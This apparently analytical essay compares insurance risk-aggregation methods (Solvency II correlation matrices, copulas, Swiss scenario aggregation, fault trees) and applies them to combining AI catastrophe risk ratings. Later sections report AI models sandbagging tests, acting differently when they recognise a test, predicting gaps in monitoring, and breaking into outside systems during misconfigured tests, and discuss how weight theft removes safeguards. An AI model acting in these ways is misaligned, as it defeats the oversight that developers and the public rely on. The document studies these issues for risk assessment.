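An assessor could know the distribution of each loss and the correlation between them exactly and still not know the distribution of the total loss. The capital an insurer needs depends on whether the worst outcomes happen together, but the correlation also depends on losses in ordinary years.

Pfeifer and Strassburger considered setting every correlation to 1, which means simply adding the capital requirements. In their examples the total was never too low, but with independent losses it was up to 48% too high. They suggested keeping the usual formula for classes of risk where its errors aren't large, and adding the requirements elsewhere.

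Pfeifer showed in *Correlation, tail dependence and diversification* that even adding the quantiles of individual losses can understate the quantile of their total. In his example, two losses have 99.5% quantiles of 50 and 40, but their total has a 99.5% quantile of 100, not 90. Each loss exceeds its own quantile in 0.5% of years. Because these years overlap only partly, at least one loss does so in 0.6% of years, and in all of those years the total is at least 100. Pfeifer could vary the correlation between the losses from −0.95 to 0.79 without affecting this result, by changing only the years in which neither loss exceeds its quantile.

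### Where the correlations come from

A regulator can compensate for the formula's errors by choosing correlations that produce the right total. If the true requirement for two risks together is *C*, and their separate requirements are *C₁* and *C₂*, the correlation to use is

*ρ* = (*C*² − *C₁*² − *C₂*²) / (2*C₁C₂*).

This is a tail correlation, and it is 0.65 for Pfeifer and Strassburger's two independent losses, although their ordinary correlation is zero. For the other two rows of the table it is 0.76 and −0.22. According to a 2014 EIOPA document cited by Paulusch and Schlütter, the regulators calibrated the standard formula with tail correlations of this kind, so the entries in the matrix aren't estimates of how losses move together in a typical year.

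Anyone who knows *C* doesn't need the formula. But tail correlations are useful to a regulator who can work out *C* once for a typical company and then let many others use the resulting correlations. EIOPA describes the correlations as valid for the average European insurer that uses the formula, so a company with an unusual mix of risks may get the wrong total.

A correlation matrix can produce the right total today and still mislead insurers about which risks to change. Paulusch and Schlütter cite research by Chen and colleagues on American property insurers, whose rules use a similar formula. The formula underestimated how much capital extra fixed-income investments should require. The insurers bought more of these investments, and their overall risk increased.

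The values are rounded. The top-level matrix contains only 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the Commission's recent change lowered one correlation by 0.25. Such values combine data with a good deal of judgement about how cautious to be.

Insurers can also ask their supervisor to approve an internal model, which replaces some or all of the standard formula. *Operational Choices for Risk Aggregation in Insurance* (Milhaud, Poncelet and Saillard, 2018) describes internal models with as many as 1,000 risks, which need about 500,000 correlations. Some correlations come from statistics, some from experts and some from automatic formulas, so the matrices are rarely consistent. For example, if the first risk nearly always rises with the second, and the second with the third, then the first and third can't nearly always move in opposite directions. Experts who consider one pair at a time can easily give correlations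 that imply they do.

Inconsistent correlations can produce absurd totals. In one of the researchers' examples, three risks have requirements of €100 million, €10 million and €40 million. The correlation between the first two is −0.9, and the other two correlations are −0.5. The formula gives a total of €74.2 million. If all three requirements rise, to €106.2 million, €16.2 million and €44.8 million, the total falls to €70.5 million.

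Companies repair inconsistent matrices with algorithms that look for a similar, consistent one. Milhaud and colleagues found that choices that should make no difference, such as the order in which a company lists its risks, could change the capital requirement by up to 6%. The standard formula's matrices are consistent.

### Combining risks in stages

The standard formula combines risks within groups and then combines the groups, and the grouping affects the total. For example, three risks of €100 million, with a correlation of 0.25 between each pair, give €212 million when combined all at once. Combining the first two gives €158 million, and combining that with the third, again at a correlation of 0.25, gives €207 million.

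The second answer is lower because the correlation between a group and a third risk isn't the same as the correlation between two single risks. In this example, the correlation between the group and the third risk should be 0.32. That figure also depends on the size of each risk in the group, so a correlation between modules that is right for one insurer can be wrong for another. Damir Filipović's *Multi-Level Risk Aggregation* (2009) examines this problem by comparing the standard formula's staged approach with one that uses a single matrix for all the basic risks.

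Splitting a risk can reduce the total too. If an insurer treats a requirement of €100 million as two of €50 million with a correlation of 0.25, the formula gives a total of €79 million. An AI developer could lower its total in the same way by splitting biological risk into known and novel weapons, unless the correlation between the two parts was 1.

The insurer adds operational risk last, on top of the combined total for its other risks. Addition implies a high correlation, which varies with the insurer's mix of risks and which the regulators never chose. Suppose an insurer's two modules of €100 million combine to €158 million, and it adds €30 million for operational risk, for a total of €188 million. To get the same result from a single matrix, operational risk would need a correlation of 0.79 with each of the two modules. For an insurer with modules of €190 million and €10 million, the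 correlation would need to be 0.96.

*Operational risk and the Solvency II capital aggregation formula* argues that the correlation implied by this hidden assumption is higher than the evidence and most industry opinion support, and that companies receive different benefits for reasons unrelated to their risk. Because the correlation isn't stated anywhere, nobody has an incentive to collect data on it. The paper recommends an explicit, low to moderate correlation.

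### What the regulators say for it

EIOPA acknowledges in its study that losses usually aren't normally distributed, that the formula misses non-linear dependence, and that it can't represent interactions such as longer lives costing more when interest rates are low. The argument for keeping the formula is that companies can understand it and apply it quickly. They need only the separate capital requirements and the correlations, not the full distribution of every loss. Regulators set the correlations cautiously to allow for the method's errors.

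*Risk aggregation in Solvency II through recursive log-normals* (Bølviken and Guillen, 2016) proposes a more accurate method than the standard formula but acknowledges reasons for using a simpler one. A detailed simulation could cost smaller insurers too much, and supervisors might find it hard to check. In the paper's example of a non-life insurer whose losses were related only through ordinary correlations, the standard formula overestimated the capital needed.

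This is a good defence of a rule that supervisors have calibrated and many companies must follow. It depends on someone having done the calibration, and a company with unusual risks can propose an internal model instead.

Many internal models use copulas, which describe how losses occur together separately from how large each loss is. The insurer replaces each loss with its rank, where 0.99 means worse than 99% of possible losses, and the copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks. Pfeifer and Strassburger's division into thirds was a simple copula. The insurer can draw thousands of random combinations from the copula, convert the ranks back to losses, add up the losses in each combination, and take the 99.5% quantile of the totals.

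Copulas differ in how they model extremes. With a Gaussian copula, the more extreme a loss in one risk, the less likely an equally extreme loss in the other, unless the risks are perfectly correlated. A Student copula lets extremes coincide at both ends, so exceptionally good years also tend to come together, while a Clayton copula can do this at only one end. Bølviken and Guillen linked catastrophe claims to ordinary non-life claims with a Clayton copula and kept the correlation at about 0.25. A method that used the correct correlation but ignored the link between extremes underestimated the capital requirement by 10–12% in one set of cases and 15–18% in another.

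EIOPA's study measured how much such choices matter. In its first phase, EIOPA collected simulated losses for 2019 from 88 individual insurers and 8 groups. It kept one insurer's separate risks fixed, replaced that insurer's assumptions about dependence with another insurer's, and recalculated its capital. Among life insurers and insurance groups, this changed the capital figure by 15–20% on average. These are regulated companies with approved models and long records of losses, so an AI developer should expect experts to disagree by at least as much.

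### Scenarios in the Swiss Solvency Test

Switzerland's own rules, the Swiss Solvency Test, differ in a way that matters for rare catastrophes. Pfeifer notes that they use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, instead of a quantile. Expected shortfall reflects how large the losses in those years are, not only the level at which they start.

The other difference is scenario aggregation. In its classic form, the insurer first estimates how its losses vary in years without any extreme event. It then adds a list of scenarios, such as a pandemic or a market crash, each with a probability and a loss. If a scenario occurs, its loss comes on top of the ordinary ones. The combined distribution is

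*F*(*x*) = *p₀F₀*(*x*) + *p₁F₀*(*x* − *c₁*) + *p₂F₀*(*x* − *c₂*) + …,

where *F₀*(*x*) is the chance that ordinary losses are no more than *x*, *p₀* is the chance that no scenario occurs, and scenario *j* has probability *pⱼ* and loss *cⱼ*. The method assumes that at most one scenario occurs in a year.

For example, suppose there are no ordinary losses and only two scenarios: a pandemic with a 0.1% chance and a loss of €1,000 million, and a market crash with a 0.5% chance and a loss of €300 million. In the worst 1% of years, the pandemic accounts for a tenth, the crash for half, and the rest have no losses. The expected shortfall is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 300, or €250 million. If the pandemic loss were ten times as large, the expected shortfall would rise to €1,150 million, while the 99.5% quantile would stay at €300 million.

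A single scenario can cover several risks. The loss for a pandemic can include life insurance claims, medical costs and falling share prices, so the insurer doesn't have to estimate a correlation between death rates and the stock market. It still has to think of the scenario and give it a probability.

### Would the formula work for AI?

To use the standard formula, a developer would need a loss for each domain, all in the same unit and at the same confidence level. Choosing a unit raises the same problems of pricing deaths that calculating expected harm does. The developer would also need to know how often severe losses in different domains coincide.

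Insurers have trouble with that second requirement even though they have far more data. If two independent risks each have a 0.5% chance of causing a severe loss each year, both will do so in the same year about once every 40,000 years. No company has records long enough to tell whether the true frequency is ten times higher. EIOPA counted joint losses in the insurers' simulations, which already contain assumptions about dependence. For AI catastrophes, a developer would have no such records and no simulation that anyone had checked.

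Experts could fill in the matrix from judgement, but correlations between rare events are hard to estimate. Model A, for example, has a 3% yearly chance of a biological catastrophe and a 0.1% chance of a cyber one. Even if every cyber catastrophe came in the same year as a biological one, the correlation would be only 0.18. An expert who entered 0.25, the most common value in the EU's matrix, would be describing something impossible. For two of Model B's 1% risks, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that if one catastrophe happened, the other would have about a 26% chance of happening in the same year. Most people would find it easier to estimate that chance directly.

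Diversification also means something different for AI risks. An insurer can use investment profits to pay for storm damage, but a year without a cyber catastrophe does not offset deaths from a pandemic.

### The catastrophe that disappears

A more basic problem is that a rare enough catastrophe has no effect on the formula at all. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a yearly probability of 0.1%. In 99.9% of years the loss is zero, so the loss exceeded with a probability of at most 0.5% is also zero. Its 99.5% quantile would be the same if it cost $100 trillion. (Subtracting the expected loss, as insurers do, would make the requirement negative, which is no more helpful, so the calculations below leave out this step.)

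Suppose there are six independent catastrophes, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Each has a 99.5% quantile of zero, so the correlation-matrix formula takes the square root of a sum of zeros and gives a total of zero, whatever the correlations. But the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is 1 − 0.999⁶, or 0.599%. This is above 0.5%, so the 99.5% quantile of the total loss is actually $1 trillion. With five catastrophes, the chance would be 0.499%, and the quantile would still be zero.

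More dependence can make the quantile smaller. If the six catastrophes always happened together, the chance of any loss would fall back to 0.1%, and the 99.5% quantile would be zero again, even though that one year in a thousand would cost $6 trillion. Setting every correlation to 1, the cautious choice for an insurer, also gives zero, because it adds the six individual quantiles, which are all zero.

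A stricter confidence level would include these catastrophes, but it creates other problems. The table compares Models A and B at two confidence levels, assuming that each catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and that the catastrophes are all independent.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% quantile by the formula, correlation 0 | 100 | 200 |
| True 99.5% quantile | 100 | 100 |
| 99.95% quantile by the formula, correlation 0 | 200 | 200 |
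| True 99.95% quantile | 100 | 200 |

At 99.5%, the formula counts A's three small risks as zero and rates B twice as bad as A. The true quantiles are equal, because two catastrophes in one year are too unlikely for either model to affect them. At 99.95%, the formula counts all four of A's risks in full and rates the models as equal. The true quantile is twice as high for B, because B's chance of two or more catastrophes in a year is 0.059%, just above the 0.05% limit. The formula therefore gives the wrong comparison at both levels, even with the correct probabilities, losses and correlations.

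### What a developer could borrow

The Swiss approach is more promising because it uses expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst years, which still counts rare catastrophes. For one catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is a fifth of its cost. The figures for six such catastrophes add up to 1.2 times the cost of one. If the six are independent, the true combined figure is almost exactly 1.0, so addition is somewhat too cautious. Adding expected shortfalls never understates the combined risk, though adding quantiles can. The square-root formula with zero correlations would give 0.49, about half the true figure.

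Scenario aggregation would also suit AI risks, because it uses the probabilities of events and doesn't need correlations. A developer could describe a scenario in which several catastrophes happen together and estimate its probability. Suppose B has a 0.2% chance each year of all four catastrophes together, and a 0.8% chance of each one alone. Each domain still has a 1% risk, so the four separate assessments wouldn't change. But the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years would be 220 units, compared with 112 if the four risks were independent.

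A developer could also easily copy EIOPA's exchange of assumptions by keeping its own estimate for each domain and recalculating the total with other people's views about dependence. At one extreme, if no two catastrophes ever happened in the same year, the average over the worst 0.5% of years would be 100 for both A and B. At the other, if they coincided as often as possible, it would be 160 for A and 400 for B. A's figure would rise less because its other three risks are so small that most of its biological catastrophes would still happen alone.

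A developer can therefore compare the two models without a full correlation matrix. If B has more than a 0.1% yearly chance of all four catastrophes happening together, its average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is above 160 units. In that case B is worse than A by this measure, no matter how A's risks are related. Experts who can't agree on six correlations might still agree on whether that chance is above 0.1%.

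## Causes that several AI risks share

The chance that B causes all four catastrophes in one year depends on how the risks are connected. A common cause is a single failure, such as the theft of a model, that raises the risk in several domains at once. One risk can also increase another, as when automated research produces models that are better at hacking. A developer can make the same mistake in several assessments, so that several ratings are wrong even if the risks are unrelated.

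### What a thief would leave behind

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own computers. The filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they would not apply to a stolen copy. Theft of the weights would therefore remove these safeguards against biological and cyber misuse at the same time, even if separate teams had built them and both sets had passed every test.

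Some protection is built into a model's weights. Anthropic removed part of its training data to make its models less capable of dangerous biology, but it reported in February that a sophisticated attacker who stole the weights could plausibly undo this with further training.

A residual risk rating assumes that the safeguards are in place, so unless the assessor has included the chance of theft, the rating holds only as long as nobody steals the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

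Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting as it closes other routes to misusing a model. Stricter customer checks, for example, make misuse through an account harder. Better safeguards against misuse can therefore increase the incentive for theft, which would remove all of those safeguards.

### How one risk feeds another

Automated research increases the other risks because better research methods tend to improve models at many things at once. Suppose a developer expects its models to go from moderate to high in both biology and cyber over the next year. If AI doubled the pace of research, both changes would take six months, and the staff would have half as long to prepare for each.

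The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, and that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast, which is its early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed that threshold, but the catastrophic risk from them was still low. The risk can be low past the threshold because a doubling is far from what Anthropic fears most. Mowshowitz quotes the company's description of that outcome, a self-reinforcing acceleration equivalent to an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

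Acceleration can also raise risk outside the company. Anthropic attached this caveat to its low ratings in February, under the heading "acceleration dynamics". It isn't sure the effect is harmful overall, partly because acceleration might bring highly advanced AI at a time when computing hardware is scarcer, which would limit further acceleration.

One shared cause is the training of other models on Claude's outputs, which could pass on several dangerous capabilities at once. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic tested its defences against this by training models on such outputs itself. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyber, but the results in biology were mixed.

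Misalignment weakens the evidence for every risk rating. A misaligned model could deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging), and its developer would then underestimate its biological, cyber and research abilities all at once. The effect runs mainly in one direction, since a mistake about a model's knowledge of virology is weak evidence about its honesty. A correlation matrix can't record that direction, because a correlation has the same value in both directions.

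Cyber risk could also increase biological risk, because an outsider might take over one of the AI agents that are exempt from the biological filters. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a weapon this way. According to ai.rud.is, the company reasons that if such takeovers worked reliably, people would already be using them to get free AI for ordinary work, and nobody seems to have done so on a significant scale. This is good evidence that no easy, repeatable method exists, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker who needs to succeed only once would fail.

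### One premise under many claims

Anthropic's August argument about misalignment starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks it relies on. Many of the argument's other claims depend on this one. Anthropic thinks pervasive misalignment is unlikely partly because it has seen none in earlier models, which is good evidence only if those models couldn't have hidden it. It also expects its monitoring to prevent most harm, which requires that the models can't evade it. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

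Some direct evidence supports the premise. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, without writing out its reasoning, solved about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes. It would therefore probably struggle to plan complicated sabotage without leaving written traces. But Mowshowitz points out that the August evidence comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour.

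The monitoring also depends heavily on the reasoning that models write out, which is useful only if training hasn't taught them to write reasoning that merely looks good. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's disclosure that several training runs accidentally let this reasoning influence the reward. This happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such errors, then found more. A recurring training fault can therefore weaken the evidence about several models.

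Ratings that depend on the same premise are more likely to be all right or all wrong together. Suppose four ratings all depend on a premise that is 95% likely to be true. If it is true, each rating has an independent 95% chance of being right. If it is false, all four are wrong. Overall, each rating is about 90% likely to be right. The chance that all four are right is 77%, compared with 66% if their errors were unrelated, but the chance that all four are wrong rises from about 0.01% to 5%.

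Using the same tool for many checks has a similar effect. Anthropic used Claude models to run and grade parts of its February alignment tests, and trusted the models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their output. In August it had Mythos 5 review its misalignment assessment. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes, opened with a note about the model's conflict of interest, and criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair, so the review had some value. But a blind spot common to all Claude models could have gone unnoticed in both the original tests and the review.

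Shared errors also matter when an assessor counts incidents. One partner had built all the misconfigured tests in which Claude broke into the four outside systems. The four cases are closer to one failure than to four as evidence about how well Anthropic isolates its tests, though each still shows how a model behaved. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case. The company found the missing transcripts only while assembling material for METR, a task that didn't depend on the failed search.

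### Eleven months without biological filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, didn't run on traffic from the contractors who rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, this traffic included 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people, whom outside vendors had vetted. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the filters and the log of suspicious requests that reviewers would have checked.

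After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the safety tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

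In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview, again without biological filters.

Anthropic said that the eleven-month gap pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". To see how large that increase could be, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer checks its safeguards poorly. If the developer checks poorly, each safeguard has a 50% chance of an unnoticed gap. If it checks well, the chance is 5%. Before anyone finds a gap, each safeguard therefore has a 14% chance of having one. Finding a gap in one safeguard raises the probability of poor checking to 71% and the chance of a gap in any other safeguard to 37%.

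If the same company maintains its cyber filters and misalignment monitoring in the same way, the discovery is therefore also evidence that they are less reliable than assumed, and an assessor who corrects only the biology rating leaves that evidence out.

### What dependence does to A and B

Model A's yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is between 3.0% and 3.3% however its risks are related, while Model B's falls from 3.9% if its risks are independent to 1% if all four catastrophes always happen together. Which model is more likely to cause a catastrophe can therefore depend entirely on how the risks are related.

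In an intermediate case, part of each domain's 1% risk comes from a shared cause that would set off all four of B's catastrophes at once, and the rest is independent. Each catastrophe does 100 units of harm.

| Yearly chance of the shared cause | At least one catastrophe | Two or more | Average harm in the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.94% | 0.06% | 112 |
| 0.3% | 3.07% | 0.33% | 286 |
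| 0.5% | 2.48% | 0.51% | 400 |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 400 |

B's expected harm is 4 units a year in every row. As the shared cause becomes more likely, years with a catastrophe become rarer but worse. If A's risks are independent, B becomes less likely than A to cause a catastrophe once the yearly chance of the shared cause reaches about 0.22%. But A's harm averages 102 units in its worst 0.5% of years, and B's average is higher in every row.

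These figures keep each domain's risk at 1%, but discovering a common cause can change that risk. Suppose B's assessors had omitted a 0.3% chance of a shared failure from all four ratings. Each domain's risk would then be about 1.3%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 3.94% to 4.23%. Discovering a common cause therefore lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe if the ratings already included the risk from that cause, and raises it if they didn't.

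### Ord on combining existential risks

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the same problem in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. In his example, one catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and another has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one is 20% if the less likely catastrophe happens only when the more likely one does, 28% if the two are independent, and 30% if they never happen together.

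Ord expects most existential risks to be positively correlated, because a major war could raise many of them and good international institutions could lower many. This correlation makes the total risk smaller than it would be if the risks were independent, which is mildly good news.

Shared causes can make catastrophes happen together, which means fewer bad years but worse ones. This is clearly better only if the harm is existential, because humanity can lose its future only once. Many of the catastrophes that AI developers assess are smaller. A cyberattack on hospitals during a pandemic, for example, would kill additional people, so having fewer bad years might not make up for their being worse.

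When the connections between risks are unclear, Ord suggests first assuming that the risks are independent, then checking how the answer changes if they are correlated. A developer that compared A and B only under independence would be hiding how much the result depends on that assumption.

Ord measures a risk's importance by how much the total risk would fall without it. If a 10% risk and a 20% risk are independent, removing the smaller one lowers the total by 8 percentage points and removing the larger one lowers it by 18, so the larger is 2.25 times as important. For model B, removing biological risk would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe from 3.94% to 2.97% if the risks were independent. If all four catastrophes always happened together, removing biological risk would leave the chance at 1%, because the other three would be as likely as before.

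The same measure works for what Ord calls risk factors, which make catastrophes more likely without being catastrophes themselves. Ord guesses that ruling out war between the great powers would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next century. Stolen model weights and faster AI progress are also risk factors. If a developer rated them separately and added those ratings to the ratings for the four domains, it would count the same harm twice. It can instead estimate how much each domain's risk would fall without them.

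### Fault trees

Engineers often model causes rather than correlations, because a correlation doesn't show a developer what to fix. A fault tree starts with the event they want to prevent and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An OR gate means any one of several failures is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must happen. For example, an attacker might get help with a weapon if the filters and reviewers both miss a request, or if the attacker has stolen the model's weights.

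When harm occurs only if every safeguard fails, and the failures are independent, the probability of harm is the product of the individual failure probabilities. For example, if a filter and a reviewer each independently miss 1% of dangerous requests, both miss 0.01%. Real safeguards are often not fully independent. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to check for air leaks. The fire damaged cables for several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

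The beta-factor model is a simple correction. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both safeguards. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is roughly

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* at 1% and *β* at 10%, this gives 0.108%, about eleven times the figure for independent failures. In Anthropic's contractor gap, one setting disabled both the filter and the log that reviewers needed, so the second safeguard was almost useless.

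Part of Anthropic's August argument also depends on how failures are related. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model would have to think about doing harm so often that the monitoring would catch it at least once. If the monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each of 20 attempts, the probability that it catches at least one is 88%. But Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitoring. If there is a 30% chance that every attempt falls into such a gap, the probability for 20 attempts drops to 61%, and further attempts could not raise it above 70%.

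To calculate a probability from a fault tree, an assessor needs a fairly complete list of failures and the probability of each. Nuclear engineers can use records of equipment failures to estimate *β*, the share of failures that have a common cause, but AI developers have few comparable records. Even without numbers, a tree shows which single failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and any failure that appears in the trees for both biology and cyber is a common cause. Fault trees are less suitable for automated research, where each advance changes the speed of the next. They also handle attackers poorly, because attackers look for the weakest branch, whereas equipment fails more or less at random.

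### Scenarios that cross domains

A cross-domain scenario starts with a single event and traces its consequences. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals model B's weights, and that the theft would have a 20% chance of leading to a biological catastrophe and, independently, a 30% chance of leading to a cyber catastrophe. Theft then accounts for 0.2 percentage points of B's 1% biological risk and 0.3 points of its 1% cyber risk. If the remaining risks are independent, the chance of both catastrophes in the same year is about 0.066%, more than six times what it would be if the two risks were fully independent.

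The correlation between the two catastrophes is still only 0.06, which an expert filling in a matrix might round to zero. The scenario is also more useful for deciding what to do, because it lets the developer compare better security with better filters. For example, halving the chance of theft would lower B's biological risk to about 0.90% and its cyber risk to about 0.85%.

For this to work, the biology and cyber teams have to make the same assumptions about who stole the weights and what the thief could do with them. They also have to exclude theft from their ordinary estimates, or the developer will count it twice. The biggest weakness is that the method only covers scenarios somebody has thought of. Before April 2026, a list of Anthropic's possible failures would probably not have included a setting that switched off both a filter and its log.

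Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry has used since the 1970s, combines fault trees with forward-looking scenarios and estimates the likelihood and harm of each path. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) proposed a version for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors start from aspects of a system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace the paths by which each could harm society. They assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card with overall risk estimates.

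Assessors can spot shared causes more easily if they start from a system's capabilities instead of a list of domains, because one capability, such as finding software flaws, can lead to several kinds of harm. They still have to estimate probabilities, mostly by judgement, and their estimate of the total risk will be wrong if they treat paths to harm that share a cause as independent.

The cyber models that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 give numerical results, but only for one domain. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers already have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so stealing the weights would not change the results. To use these models in an overall judgment, a developer would have to include the probability that attackers get such access, and use the same probability of weight theft in its biology model.
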